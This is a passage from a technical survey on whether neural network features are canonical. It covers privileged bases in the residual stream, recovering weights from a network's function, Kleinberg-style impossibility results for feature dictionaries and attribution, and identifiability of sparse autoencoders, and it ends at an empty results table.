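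These restrictions single out the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if every change allowed for ReLU maps a finite set of directions onto itself, then every direction in the set lies along a neuron's axis. Any other direction has at least two nonzero entries, and rescaling one of them by different amounts produces infinitely many new directions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, can narrow the choice further by favouring some rescalings over others.

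Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether the nonlinearity affects interpretability. In the image classifier ResNet-50, they counted how many units in a layer matched a labelled visual concept, and found fewer matches as they rotated the basis away from the neuron axes. When they trained a version without the ReLU at that layer's output, rotation no longer reduced the count. In ConvNeXt, another classifier with no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased it. This is evidence that ReLU makes concepts more likely to align with individual neurons, although the networks without it had far fewer matching units in any basis. But these results don't show that neurons are the features, because the Arabic-script direction that Bricken and colleagues found matched no single neuron, even though its layer has a nonlinearity.

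### The residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer has much less of a preferred basis, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, which can be adjusted to cancel out a change of coordinates.

Normalisation layers limit this freedom. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides the stream's vector by its root-mean-square size before it enters each block. This still allows rotations, which preserve that size, but rules out uneven stretching. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so, as Karasan notes, the permitted rotations must leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Because rotations preserve angles, the distortions in Cain's experiments do not carry over to the stream itself in such models. The architecture still gives no direction in the stream a special role, except for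 (1, 1, …, 1) under LayerNorm.

There is more freedom inside an attention head, which copies information through two matrices in succession. François and Ravera (2026) point out in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* that any invertible change of basis between the two matrices leaves their product, and so the head's output, unchanged.

In trained transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream nevertheless behave differently from the rest. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why a few coordinates take extremely large values. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation would look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher,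 but after a random rotation of the activations it was almost exactly 3.

Rotating the stream out of these coordinates and compensating in the weights barely affected the model's loss. A model trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original, and its stream had a kurtosis of about 3. After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, an optimiser that scales the update to each weight separately.

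Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates rotate with the coordinates. The kurtosis was more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam and about equal to it with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. So the preferred coordinates in this model are a by-product of how it was trained, and their prominence alone is no reason to treat them as features.

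### Recovering the weights from the function

For some networks, the input-output function determines the neurons. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer,

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ tanh(bₙx + cₙ).

Reordering the neurons does not change f. Reversing the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together also leaves f unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). As *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) explains, Sussmann proved in 1992 that these are the only changes that preserve the function if no neuron is redundant. Such a network with three hidden neurons therefore has exactly 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings of its weights.

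A neuron is redundant if its output weight is zero, if it ignores the input, or if it duplicates another neuron up to sign. Two identical neurons with output weights 1 and 2 have the same effect as two with output weights −5 and 8, so the function does not determine the individual weights. Networks with redundant neurons make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that training does not choose weights at random and may favour these simpler solutions.

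Fefferman extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks of any depth, and *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) sketches the proof. The proof lets the input take complex values, because tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points in the complex plane. Each first-layer neuron therefore has an evenly spaced row of such points, whose spacing and position give its weight and bias up to sign. In the next layer, infinitely many new points accumulate around each of the old ones. The levels of accumulation determine the number of layers, and the detailed pattern determines the weights one layer at a time.

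The theorem assumes that no weights or biases are zero, that the biases in a layer differ in size, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Randomly chosen weights almost surely meet these conditions. But Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) object in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* that networks used in practice often have zero biases and missing connections.

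*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a network's nonlinearity is a power such as z³ and no layer is wider than the one before, generally only finitely many settings of the weights produce the same function, not counting reorderings and rescalings of the neurons. The paper cites a similar result for ReLU networks.

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves that, for stacks of softmax attention layers without MLPs or skip connections, the network's function generally determines how strongly each layer links any two tokens, but not the separate query and key matrices that produce those links. Even exact determination can be useless in practice, since detecting the last layer's contribution from the network's behaviour around the zero input requires third derivatives in a one-layer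 network and 55th derivatives in a four-layer network.

Where these theorems establish full uniqueness for MLPs, the neurons are canonical. This does not make them easier to understand, because a polysemantic neuron has an equally polysemantic counterpart in every equivalent network.

### The objection from definite weights

One might reply that a trained network has one set of weights, so an analyst who wants to know how that network works can ignore the rewritten versions. The definition of a canonical decomposition seems to allow this, since it requires a rule that works from the network, not from its function alone.

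But engineers do rotate the residual streams of real models. Karasan describes two methods for compressing language models, QuaRot and SpinQuant, that do this and absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights. At full precision, the rotated model gives the same outputs by the same steps. A rule that treated the stream's coordinates as features would assign the two copies different features and would need some reason to prefer one copy. The original came first and Adam shaped its axes, but those are facts about how it was trained, not about what it computes.

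The objection is right that weights contain information that activations lack, and an analyst can use it without relying on the stream's axes. Each MLP neuron reads the stream along one direction, given by its input weights, and if we rotate the stream, that direction rotates with it. Listing these directions is therefore an equivariant rule, and it gives a finite list even when the activations are perfectly symmetric. So the symmetry argument limits methods that use only activations, such as standard sparse autoencoders, but not methods that also use the weights. Equivariance doesn't pick out a single list, however, because the directions along which the neurons write to the stream form another finite list that rotates in the same way.

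## Whether the clustering theorem carries over to features

A rule for finding features is similar to a clustering function. A clustering function takes distances and returns a partition, while a feature-finding rule takes a network and its data and returns a dictionary, with a sparse code for each input. If Kleinberg's argument applied to all such rules, anyone hoping for canonical features would have to give up at least one of three natural demands. The argument applies in one special case, but the general case differs from clustering in ways that affect the proof.

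### Translating the axioms

For features, Scale-Invariance becomes invariance to reparametrisation. *ElliCE* (2026), a paper on advising people how to change a model's decision about them, gives the simplest example. Multiply the weights and constants of a ReLU layer by a positive number α, and divide the next layer's weights by α. Because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z), the output stays the same. Every activation becomes α times as long, and so does every distance between activations. Scale-Invariance covers exactly this change, so the rule should find the same features, with the atoms or the coefficients rescaled to match.

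*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* places a similar requirement on probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. It requires a family of probes to be stable under any invertible linear map combined with a shift. This is much stronger than Scale-Invariance. Three activations in a plane form a triangle, and such a map can turn any triangle into any other. A rule whose groupings don't change under these maps must group the three activations the same way whether two of them nearly coincide or all three are far apart. In practice, activations far outnumber dimensions, so the requirement is less restrictive. For example, a rule can whiten the activations and then measure distances.

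For features, richness requires that any dictionary could be the answer for suitable activations. Principal component analysis fails this requirement because its directions are always at right angles. A sparse autoencoder with the usual penalty also fails, even with a dictionary of any size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. Suppose a dictionary had perpendicular atoms for "dog" and "poodle", and every poodle activated both with strength 1. The penalty for each poodle would be 2. Replacing "poodle" with an atom halfway between the two would reconstruct the same activation with a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, and leave "dog" for the other breeds, so the nested pair is never optimal, whatever the data.

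For features, consistency requires the rule to return the same features after we sharpen the ones it found. Suppose the rule returns a dictionary, and we then remove from each activation the part that the dictionary did not reconstruct. The dictionary now fits perfectly, so the rule should return it again. This translation is the loosest of the three, because we could also sharpen features by making the codes sparser or by spreading the atoms apart. The main objection to Kleinberg's axiom also applies here, since a change that improves one description may improve another even more.

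### One active atom per input

Suppose each input activates exactly one atom, with weight one. The rebuilt activation is then that atom, and the code partitions the inputs into groups that share an atom. If the rule minimises squared error, the best atom for each group is the average of the group's activations, and the method is k-means.

Kleinberg's theorem also requires that the partition depend only on distances. A rule meets this requirement if it uses only the activations and gives the same partition when they are rotated, reflected or shifted, all of which the next layer can undo. Two sets of activations with the same pairwise distances differ only by these changes, so the rule must group them in the same way. Such a rule is therefore a clustering function, and it cannot satisfy Scale-Invariance, Richness and Consistency together.

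Activations are points in a space, so they cannot produce every possible set of pairwise distances, but Kleinberg notes that the proof still works for points in Euclidean space. The antichain result also carries over. If a rule of this kind satisfies Scale-Invariance and Consistency and can return a dictionary with one atom for all dogs, it can never return a dictionary that differs only in splitting that atom into poodles and terriers. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes do return both broad and narrow features, a pattern called feature splitting that is relevant to Leask and colleagues' case against canonical units. This does not contradict the antichain result, because changing the autoencoder's size changes the rule.

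### Dictionary size and sparsity as stopping rules

The stopping rules for single linkage have close counterparts in dictionary learning. Fixing the number of atoms is like fixing k, the number of clusters, because it rules out dictionaries of any other size.

The sparsity penalty λ works like the fixed cutoff r. If an activation has length s and lies along an atom of length one, a coefficient z gives a loss of (s − z)² + λz. The best coefficient is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2 and s = 0.8, the atom is inactive. If we multiply the layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but s is now 8 and the best coefficient is 7, so the atom is strongly active.

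One way to avoid this is to divide all activations by their average length before training. The method then satisfies Scale-Invariance, but sharpening one feature can erase another. Suppose half the inputs have an activation of length 2 along one direction, and the other half have length 2 along a perpendicular direction. After the division, every activation has length 1, and with λ = 1 each direction gets an atom with a best coefficient of 0.5. If the activations along one direction become ten times longer, this only moves the two groups farther apart. But the average length rises to 11, so the division shrinks the unchanged activations to about 0.18. This is below λ/2, so their best coefficient on any atom of length one is zero. Single linkage has the same problem when its cutoff is a fraction of the largest distance.

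These settings are arbitrary only if nothing in the data determines them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a sparse autoencoder learns incorrect features when the number of active units per input is set wrong, which presupposes that a correct number exists. Kleinberg's theorem does not rule out that real activations have such a number. If they do, an analyst who sets the sparsity is estimating a fact about the network, just as someone who asks for two clusters is right to do so when the points form two well-separated groups.

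But accuracy alone does not reveal the right setting. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines, for each level of complexity, the smallest error that any explanation of at most that complexity can achieve. This error never rises as the permitted complexity increases. If it drops sharply and then levels off, the plateau suggests where to stop, but if it falls smoothly, the analyst has to choose. In either case, more than one explanation might achieve the smallest error at a given level of complexity.

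### Several atoms, overlapping atoms and weights

Consistency has no direct translation for most proposed decompositions, because they allow several atoms to be active at once. In a partition, two headlines are either in the same cluster or in different ones, so we know whether to shrink or stretch the distance between them. With features, a headline about tennis in England and one about tennis in France share one feature and differ in another, so sharpening "tennis" would bring them closer and sharpening "England" would push them apart.

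A partition also cannot express the evidence that combinations of features provide. If two features are each either present or absent, the activations are 0, a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂, the corners of a parallelogram. A partition into these four groups cannot record that the last activation is the sum of the two before it. Ten such features give 1,024 combinations, which ten atoms can describe. A rule that allows several active atoms doesn't have to return a partition, so the contradiction for partitions doesn't automatically apply to it. The uniqueness theorem that Kleinberg later proved with Peng and colleagues relies on data with many such combinations.

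Overlap between atoms causes a difficulty that partitions do not have. Suppose a dictionary contains the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length one. The activation (3, 1) can then be reconstructed perfectly by more than one code with two active atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two autoencoders can share all their atoms and still assign different sparse codes, and notes that this is well known in the study of sparse codes. The paper presents this as an impossibility theorem, but it concerns ambiguity within a fixed dictionary, whereas Kleinberg's theorem concerns how a rule's outputs on different data relate to each other.

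Limiting the overlap between atoms removes the ambiguity. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, extend a classical condition under which codes with at most K active atoms are distinguishable. The condition requires the overlap between any two atoms, measured by their inner product, to be less than 1/(2K − 1). For K = 1 the limit is 1, so with ordinary inner products, any two unit-length atoms that lie along different lines satisfy it. The limit falls to 1/3 for K = 2 and about 0.05 for K = 10. In the dictionary of four directions, some overlaps are about 0.71, which is above the limit for K = 2.

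Hu and colleagues score a dictionary by the largest quantile at which its overlaps and its numbers of active atoms still meet this condition. They measure overlap with an inner product derived from the activations. Neurons generally scored low. A new type of sparse autoencoder scored above 0.98 on average in all eight combinations of model and data set, while explaining between 86% and 97% of the variance. Hu and colleagues call this score "stability". A high score means that the codes are nearly unambiguous once the dictionary is fixed. The score does not measure whether a second training run finds the same atoms, and another dictionary might score just as well.

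The weights make the biggest difference to whether the theorem carries over. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that methods such as sparse autoencoders are likely to find features that explain the statistical structure of the activations rather than the features the model uses in its computations. Two networks can have identical activations at a layer, while the next layer uses only the first coordinate in one network and the sum of two coordinates in the other. Any rule that depends only on distances between activations will give the same features for both networks.

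A rule that uses the weights can satisfy all three translated demands, even with one active atom per input. The network multiplies each activation h in its last hidden layer by W to get the scores Wh for the possible answers. The rule defines the distance between two inputs as the distance between their scores, then groups the inputs by single linkage with a fixed cutoff r. Reparametrisation changes h and W but not Wh, so the groups stay the same. Every grouping can be produced by some choice of activations and weights. The groups also stay the same when score distances shrink within groups and grow between them. Kleinberg's proof doesn't apply because it rescales the distances while holding everything else fixed, whereas in a network the weights change to compensate when the activations are rescaled.

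*Meta-Learning to Cluster* (2019) obtains a similar result for algorithms that learn how to cluster, and single linkage is again the example that meets all three modified axioms. Extra information can therefore remove the contradiction, but it does not make the answer canonical. The rule based on scores still needs a cutoff. A difference of 1 in the scores may have a definite meaning, as a distance of 50 metres does for houses, but the analyst must still decide that the difference is what matters.

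### The missing theorem and its nearest relative

Nobody appears to have published an impossibility theorem for feature dictionaries or circuits based on counterparts of Kleinberg's three axioms. No general theorem yet shows the opposite, that recovered features are a model's unique and complete ontology, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning.

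The closest published result concerns node embedding, which places the nodes of a graph in a space so that similar nodes are close together. Roddenberry, Zhu and Segarra (2021), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Node Embedding*, took Kleinberg's paper as their model. An embedding method in their sense starts with distances between nodes, and possibly some attributes of each node, and returns new distances. They prove that no method has all three of these properties:

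- When there are only two nodes, their new distance depends only on their old distance and their attributes.
- If a map from one graph to another increases no distance and no difference in attributes, it increases no new distance.
- For every pair of nodes in a graph of three or more, some increase in the other distances changes the pair's new distance.

To see the conflict, let i and j be the closest pair in a graph of three nodes, and let k have the same attributes as i. We can map the graph of i and j alone into the larger graph, and we can map the larger graph back by sending k to i. The second map doesn't increase any distance, because k is at least as far from j as i is. The new distance between i and j must therefore be the same in both graphs, however far away we move k. This contradicts the last property.

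Partitions are a special case, in which the new distance is zero within a cluster and a fixed positive number between clusters. The theorem therefore gives another impossibility result for clustering. But the methods it covers still output distances between given objects, not atoms and sparse codes, so it doesn't cover dictionaries either.

### Impossibility theorems about credit for inputs

The best developed impossibility theorems for explanations of models concern attribution, which divides credit for a model's output among its input variables. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study complete and linear methods that compare an input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average over the training data. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the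 baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's credit depends only on its own function and its own baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common attribution methods, have both properties.

A complete method can give a variable the same credit in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. Let x be the only input variable, with the input at 0 and the baseline at −1. Model A outputs x everywhere. Model B outputs −x between −0.2 and 0.2, and below −0.2 it follows a straight line down to −1 at x = −1. Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so a complete method gives x a credit of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 0 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Linearity extends the example to models with many variables, since the other variables can contribute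 nothing.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two behaviours near the input that a user might want to tell apart. The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input, and that the class of models includes suitable piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. If a test uses only a variable's credit to decide between the two behaviours, its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

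A worst-case theorem might reveal little about the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether credits could be used to predict if raising an input variable would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler local methods, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. This failure is specific to using credits to answer these questions. Users who can state exactly which change they care about can make that change, run the model repeatedly and see what happens.

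Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider instead a ranking of input variables by their overall importance. They compare models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one variable above another whenever the model's credits do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
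- It is complete if it places every pair of variables in some order.

Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. One model relies more on income, and a second, equally accurate model relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say income. If the ranking is stable, it must put income higher for both models. But a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio higher for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The proof assumes only that two models disagree in this way, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

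Correlation alone does not guarantee that such models exist. If two variables are interchangeable in the data, we can swap their roles in one model to get another that is equally accurate and has the opposite ranking. But if income predicts default better than the debt ratio does, every good model may rank income higher. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, so disagreement is common in practice. They propose giving up completeness by averaging the credits over many trained models and reporting a tie where the average shows no real difference.

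"Complete" means different things in the two papers. For Bilodeau and colleagues, the credits must add up to the right total, while for Caraker and colleagues, the ranking must have no ties. A method can meet either condition without the other. Caraker and colleagues point out this difference, but they wrongly describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both. The theorem shows that credits with both properties may not answer the user's question.

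Neither theorem rules out a unique set of features or circuits. Both take the input variables as given and concern only how much credit each one gets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend only on a network's input-output function, so they give the same credits to two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps. If the units of a sparse autoencoder were treated as inputs to the rest of the network, the first theorem would apply to them given a rich enough model class, but it would still take the dictionary as given. The theorem on rankings compares different trained models, whereas a canonical decomposition has to be unique only for one network. For a single model, sorting the variables by credit gives a faithful and complete ranking unless two credits are equal.

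Several of these results show that three reasonable properties conflict, so there might be a common theorem behind them. Kleinberg cited Arrow's theorem from economics as a model for the axiomatic approach. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings always respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of candidates using only the voters' rankings of that pair, and avoids giving one voter complete control.

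Caraker and colleagues tried to derive their theorem and Arrow's from a shared framework, treating models as voters and input variables as candidates, but concluded that no worthwhile unification exists. Their stability condition requires one fixed ranking for all models, which obviously cannot agree with two models that disagree. Arrow's result is deeper because the conflict remains even though the collective ranking may depend on every ballot. Kleinberg's theorem is closer to Arrow's in this respect, since its three axioms conflict even though a clustering function may return a different partition for every set of distances.

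## When independence or sparsity makes a decomposition unique

Kleinberg's axioms make no assumption about where the data came from. Statisticians commonly assume instead that hidden features of a certain kind generated the data, and ask whether the data determine those features. For a layer of a network, we can assume that each activation is a combination of atoms, x = Az. The analyst sees many activations x but knows neither the dictionary A nor the strengths z.

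Without further assumptions, the problem has no unique solution. For any invertible matrix T,

Az = (AT⁻¹)(Tz),

so the atoms AT⁻¹ with strengths Tz fit the data equally well. Each assumption about A or z rules out some choices of T. If we assume that z is sparse, for example, then T is acceptable only if Tz is sparse too. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, turn this idea into a general theorem, which also covers many nonlinear and noisy relations between features and activations. Under mild technical conditions, the features are identifiable if the only transformations compatible with all the assumptions are harmless ones, such as reordering the features.

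The theorem applies to clustering too. If a population consists of a given number of clusters, each with a different Gaussian distribution, the distribution of the whole population determines the size, centre and shape of every cluster. This is consistent with Kleinberg's theorem, because Kleinberg's axioms apply to every possible set of distances, while this result applies only to clusters of an assumed shape.

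### Independent features

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) assumes the features are statistically independent, so the strength of one carries no information about the others. It usually also assumes no more features than dimensions. Since the scale of each feature is arbitrary, we can set every variance to 1. The entries of Tz must then also be uncorrelated with variance 1, so T must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

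Independence rules out most rotations. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. If z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian instead, they stay independent under every rotation.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independent features are unique up to order and scale, including sign, unless more than one of them is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar derive this from Darmois's theorem, which concerns two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the two sums are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian. Any rotation that does more than reorder features and flip signs puts at least two features into more than one sum each, so the sums can be independent only if those features are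 Gaussian.

Neither assumption suits language models well. Features of text are rarely independent. For example, most headlines about Wimbledon are also about tennis. Like principal component analysis, this form of ICA also cannot separate features in superposition.

### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixtures

Now suppose x = g(z), where g is an unknown invertible function that need not be linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence no longer determines the features. A nonlinear function can turn any independent features with continuous distributions into independent standard Gaussian ones, which remain independent under any rotation.

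For example, suppose two independent features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an input has z = (0.9, 0.5). Converting these numbers from percentiles to values of a standard Gaussian gives (1.28, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.82, 0.82). Across the whole population, each step keeps the two features independent, and the last step makes them uniform again. But each new feature mixes the old ones, so lowering the first original feature from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers both new features from 0.82 to 0.5.

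If f is the whole transformation, then the new features f(z) combined by g∘f⁻¹ produce the same data as the original features z combined by g, because g(f⁻¹(f(z))) = g(z). Other angles of rotation give infinitely many more descriptions of the same data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version for any two or more independent features with a probability density. They studied disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's position in an image. Any representation that separates the factors under one description mixes them under another, and unlabelled data cannot show which description is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses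 that this holds even with unlimited data. It adds that the theorem concerns arbitrary data sets, and that structure in real data may lead some methods to the right factors.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with known factors, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. The seed and the settings mattered more than the method. Some models did separate the factors well, but they found no reliable way to identify those models without the true labels.

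### Information that restores uniqueness

Extra information can rule out the mixed descriptions. In the example above, suppose we know that two images differ in exactly one factor. Both new features change between those images, so they cannot be the true ones. Squires and Ravikumar list other kinds of helpful information, including variables recorded alongside the data, interventions on the factors, and labels.

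Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out what class labels contribute. They assume that the hidden features z determine the probability of each label y through p(y|z) = softmax(W\*z), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. A network receives the input g(z), computes an activation h(z) from it and predicts softmax(Uh(z)). If its predictions are exactly right, the logarithm of the ratio of any two labels' probabilities must also be right. This logarithm is linear in z under the true model and linear in h(z) in the network. The part of h(z) that affects the predictions must therefore be linear in z, even though g is nonlinear.

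The argument requires at least as many neurons as the rank of W\*, which is the number of independent directions in z that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt prove that if there are fewer neurons and the features can vary freely in every direction, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

Labels reduce the nonlinear problem to the linear one, but the matrix A is still unknown. Under strong assumptions, each neuron then represents a single feature. The network must have exactly as many neurons as there are features, its activations must be nonnegative, and training must favour small activations. The features must also be nonnegative and follow a particular exponential distribution within each class. In simulations that met these conditions, neurons with a ReLU matched single features after training, while neurons with a linear output still mixed them.

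### Sparse codes over a known dictionary

Sparsity can make features unique even when there are more of them than dimensions. Suppose for now that we know the dictionary, and that it has three atoms, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2. No atom is a multiple of another, so if an activation has a code with one active atom, it has only one such code. With two active atoms, codes are no longer unique:

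(2, 1) = 2a₁ + a₂ = a₁ + √2a₃.

Negative coefficients would allow a third code, 2√2a₃ − a₂. The usual penalty in a sparse autoencoder favours a₁ + √2a₃, for which the penalty is 2.41, compared with 3 for the other nonnegative code. This determines which code the autoencoder should return, but it isn't evidence of which features were present.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. In the example, any two atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. If the spark is greater than 2K, an activation has at most one code with K or fewer active atoms. If two different codes z and z′ of this kind gave the same activation, then A(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries, at most 2K atoms would then be dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2K. The example meets this condition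 for K = 1 but not for K = 2. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the condition can hold only if K is at most d/2.

The spark condition does not guarantee that codes are stable when reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose two atoms of length one have an inner product of 0.99. They are linearly independent, but the code (1, −1), which has length 1.41, produces an activation of length 0.14. A small error in the activation can therefore correspond to a large change in the code.

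The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. A dictionary D has this property at level δ if, for every sufficiently sparse z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

When δ is small, D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. To compare two codes with K active atoms each, we apply the property to their difference, which has up to 2K nonzero entries. If δ < 1 and both codes reconstruct an activation to within ε, they can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For the two nearly parallel atoms, δ is 0.99, so with ε = 0.01 the codes can differ by as much as 0.2. If the atoms are perpendicular, the limit is 0.02.

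Both properties are hard to check. Computing the spark is NP-hard, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has more than 10⁹⁶ subsets of size 40. The largest overlap between any two atoms is easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. Hu and colleagues build on a condition of this kind.

### When the dictionary is unknown

In a trained network, we have to find the atoms as well as the codes. A classical theorem, which Squires and Ravikumar adapt from Aharon and colleagues (2006), gives conditions under which the activations determine both, up to order and scale. The activations must be exact combinations of at most K atoms, the spark must be greater than 2K, and every set of K atoms must occur together with coefficients that vary over a continuous range.

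The case K = 2 shows why this works. Activations that use atoms 1 and 2 fill out a plane, and so do those that use atoms 1 and 3. These two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of atom 1. The plane for atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane for atoms 3 and 4 only at the origin, because a spark greater than 4 makes the four atoms independent. So the lines where planes meet are exactly the directions of the atoms. The spark condition rules out having four atoms in three dimensions, because they would always be dependent. In that case, any two different planes through the origin would meet in a line, and some of those lines would not be atoms.

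The theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size, and its conditions are hard to meet. Many combinations of features may never occur in text, and no sparse dictionary reconstructs real activations exactly. Squires and Ravikumar say the theory still has to deal with cases where no model of the assumed kind fits the data. They also note that ordinary SAE training does not enforce the spark condition, and suggest checking it after training. A dictionary that passes is identifiable only among dictionaries that also satisfy the condition. Dorrell notes that recent theorems on when SAEs recover sparse features also rely on specific assumptions about the data.

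Good scores on standard evaluations are not evidence that these assumptions hold. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Zhou and Klindt combine sparsity with their result on labels. They assume that the labels depend on a sparse z only through A\*z, where A\* is a matrix with fewer rows than columns and a spark greater than 2K. The network's activations then inherit the spark of A\*, so in principle sparse coding can recover more features than there are neurons. The theorem covers compression that comes from the labels, but not compression that occurs because the network has too few neurons to represent everything the labels depend on.

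Their simulations also show that a learning method may not fully recover the features even when the decomposition is unique. Supervised sparse decoding recovered the features almost perfectly, but unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when one feature was active at a time, and did worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt regard the assumption that a true sparse process underlies real data as the largest gap in their theory.

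### Near-uniqueness for sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for imperfect reconstruction. They call an SAE identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is weaker than recovering the true features, since both runs could find the same wrong ones. But if there is one true set of features and the two runs give different results, at least one run is wrong.

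The paper's impossibility theorem is that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still assign different codes. The proof uses a dictionary in which two atoms span the same plane as two others, so an encoder can replace one pair with the other without changing the reconstruction. This dictionary is artificial, because all its atoms lie in a space whose dimension equals the number of active atoms. The theorem shows only that such a dictionary exists, not that training tends to produce one, although the abstract describes SAEs as "highly unstable" on theoretical grounds.

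Their positive theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree. Both must satisfy the following:

- Whenever we pool the atoms active on any two inputs, the pooled atoms satisfy the restricted isometry property with δ < 1.
- For every atom, some two inputs have that atom in common and no other.
- For each set of atoms that occurs together, the coefficients vary in every direction.
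- The reconstruction error never exceeds a small bound ε.

The two SAEs' dictionaries and codes then approximately match after a single reordering of the atoms and some sign changes, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does. The proof extends the argument about planes. Inputs with the same active atoms lie close to a flat patch of activation space, and since both SAEs reconstruct these inputs accurately, the patches from the two SAEs must nearly coincide. If two patches share one atom in one SAE, the matching patches must also share one atom in the other, and these two atoms must point in nearly the same direction.

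The advantage over the classical conditions is that only combinations of atoms that actually occur matter, and researchers can estimate from samples how well those combinations satisfy the isometry property. While formalising the proof in Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the coefficients was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

### Tests on synthetic and real activations

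Nelson and colleagues started from a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and made three successive changes. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty that pushes atoms towards the isometry property, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

They trained each version several times with different seeds and matched the atoms from each pair of runs. For each input, they divided the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in either. The synthetic and real activations both had 768 dimensions. The synthetic ones came from 4,096 random atoms, and the real ones came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time.

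| Version | Overlap of active atoms, synthetic data | Overlap of active atoms, Pythia-160M | Mean squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
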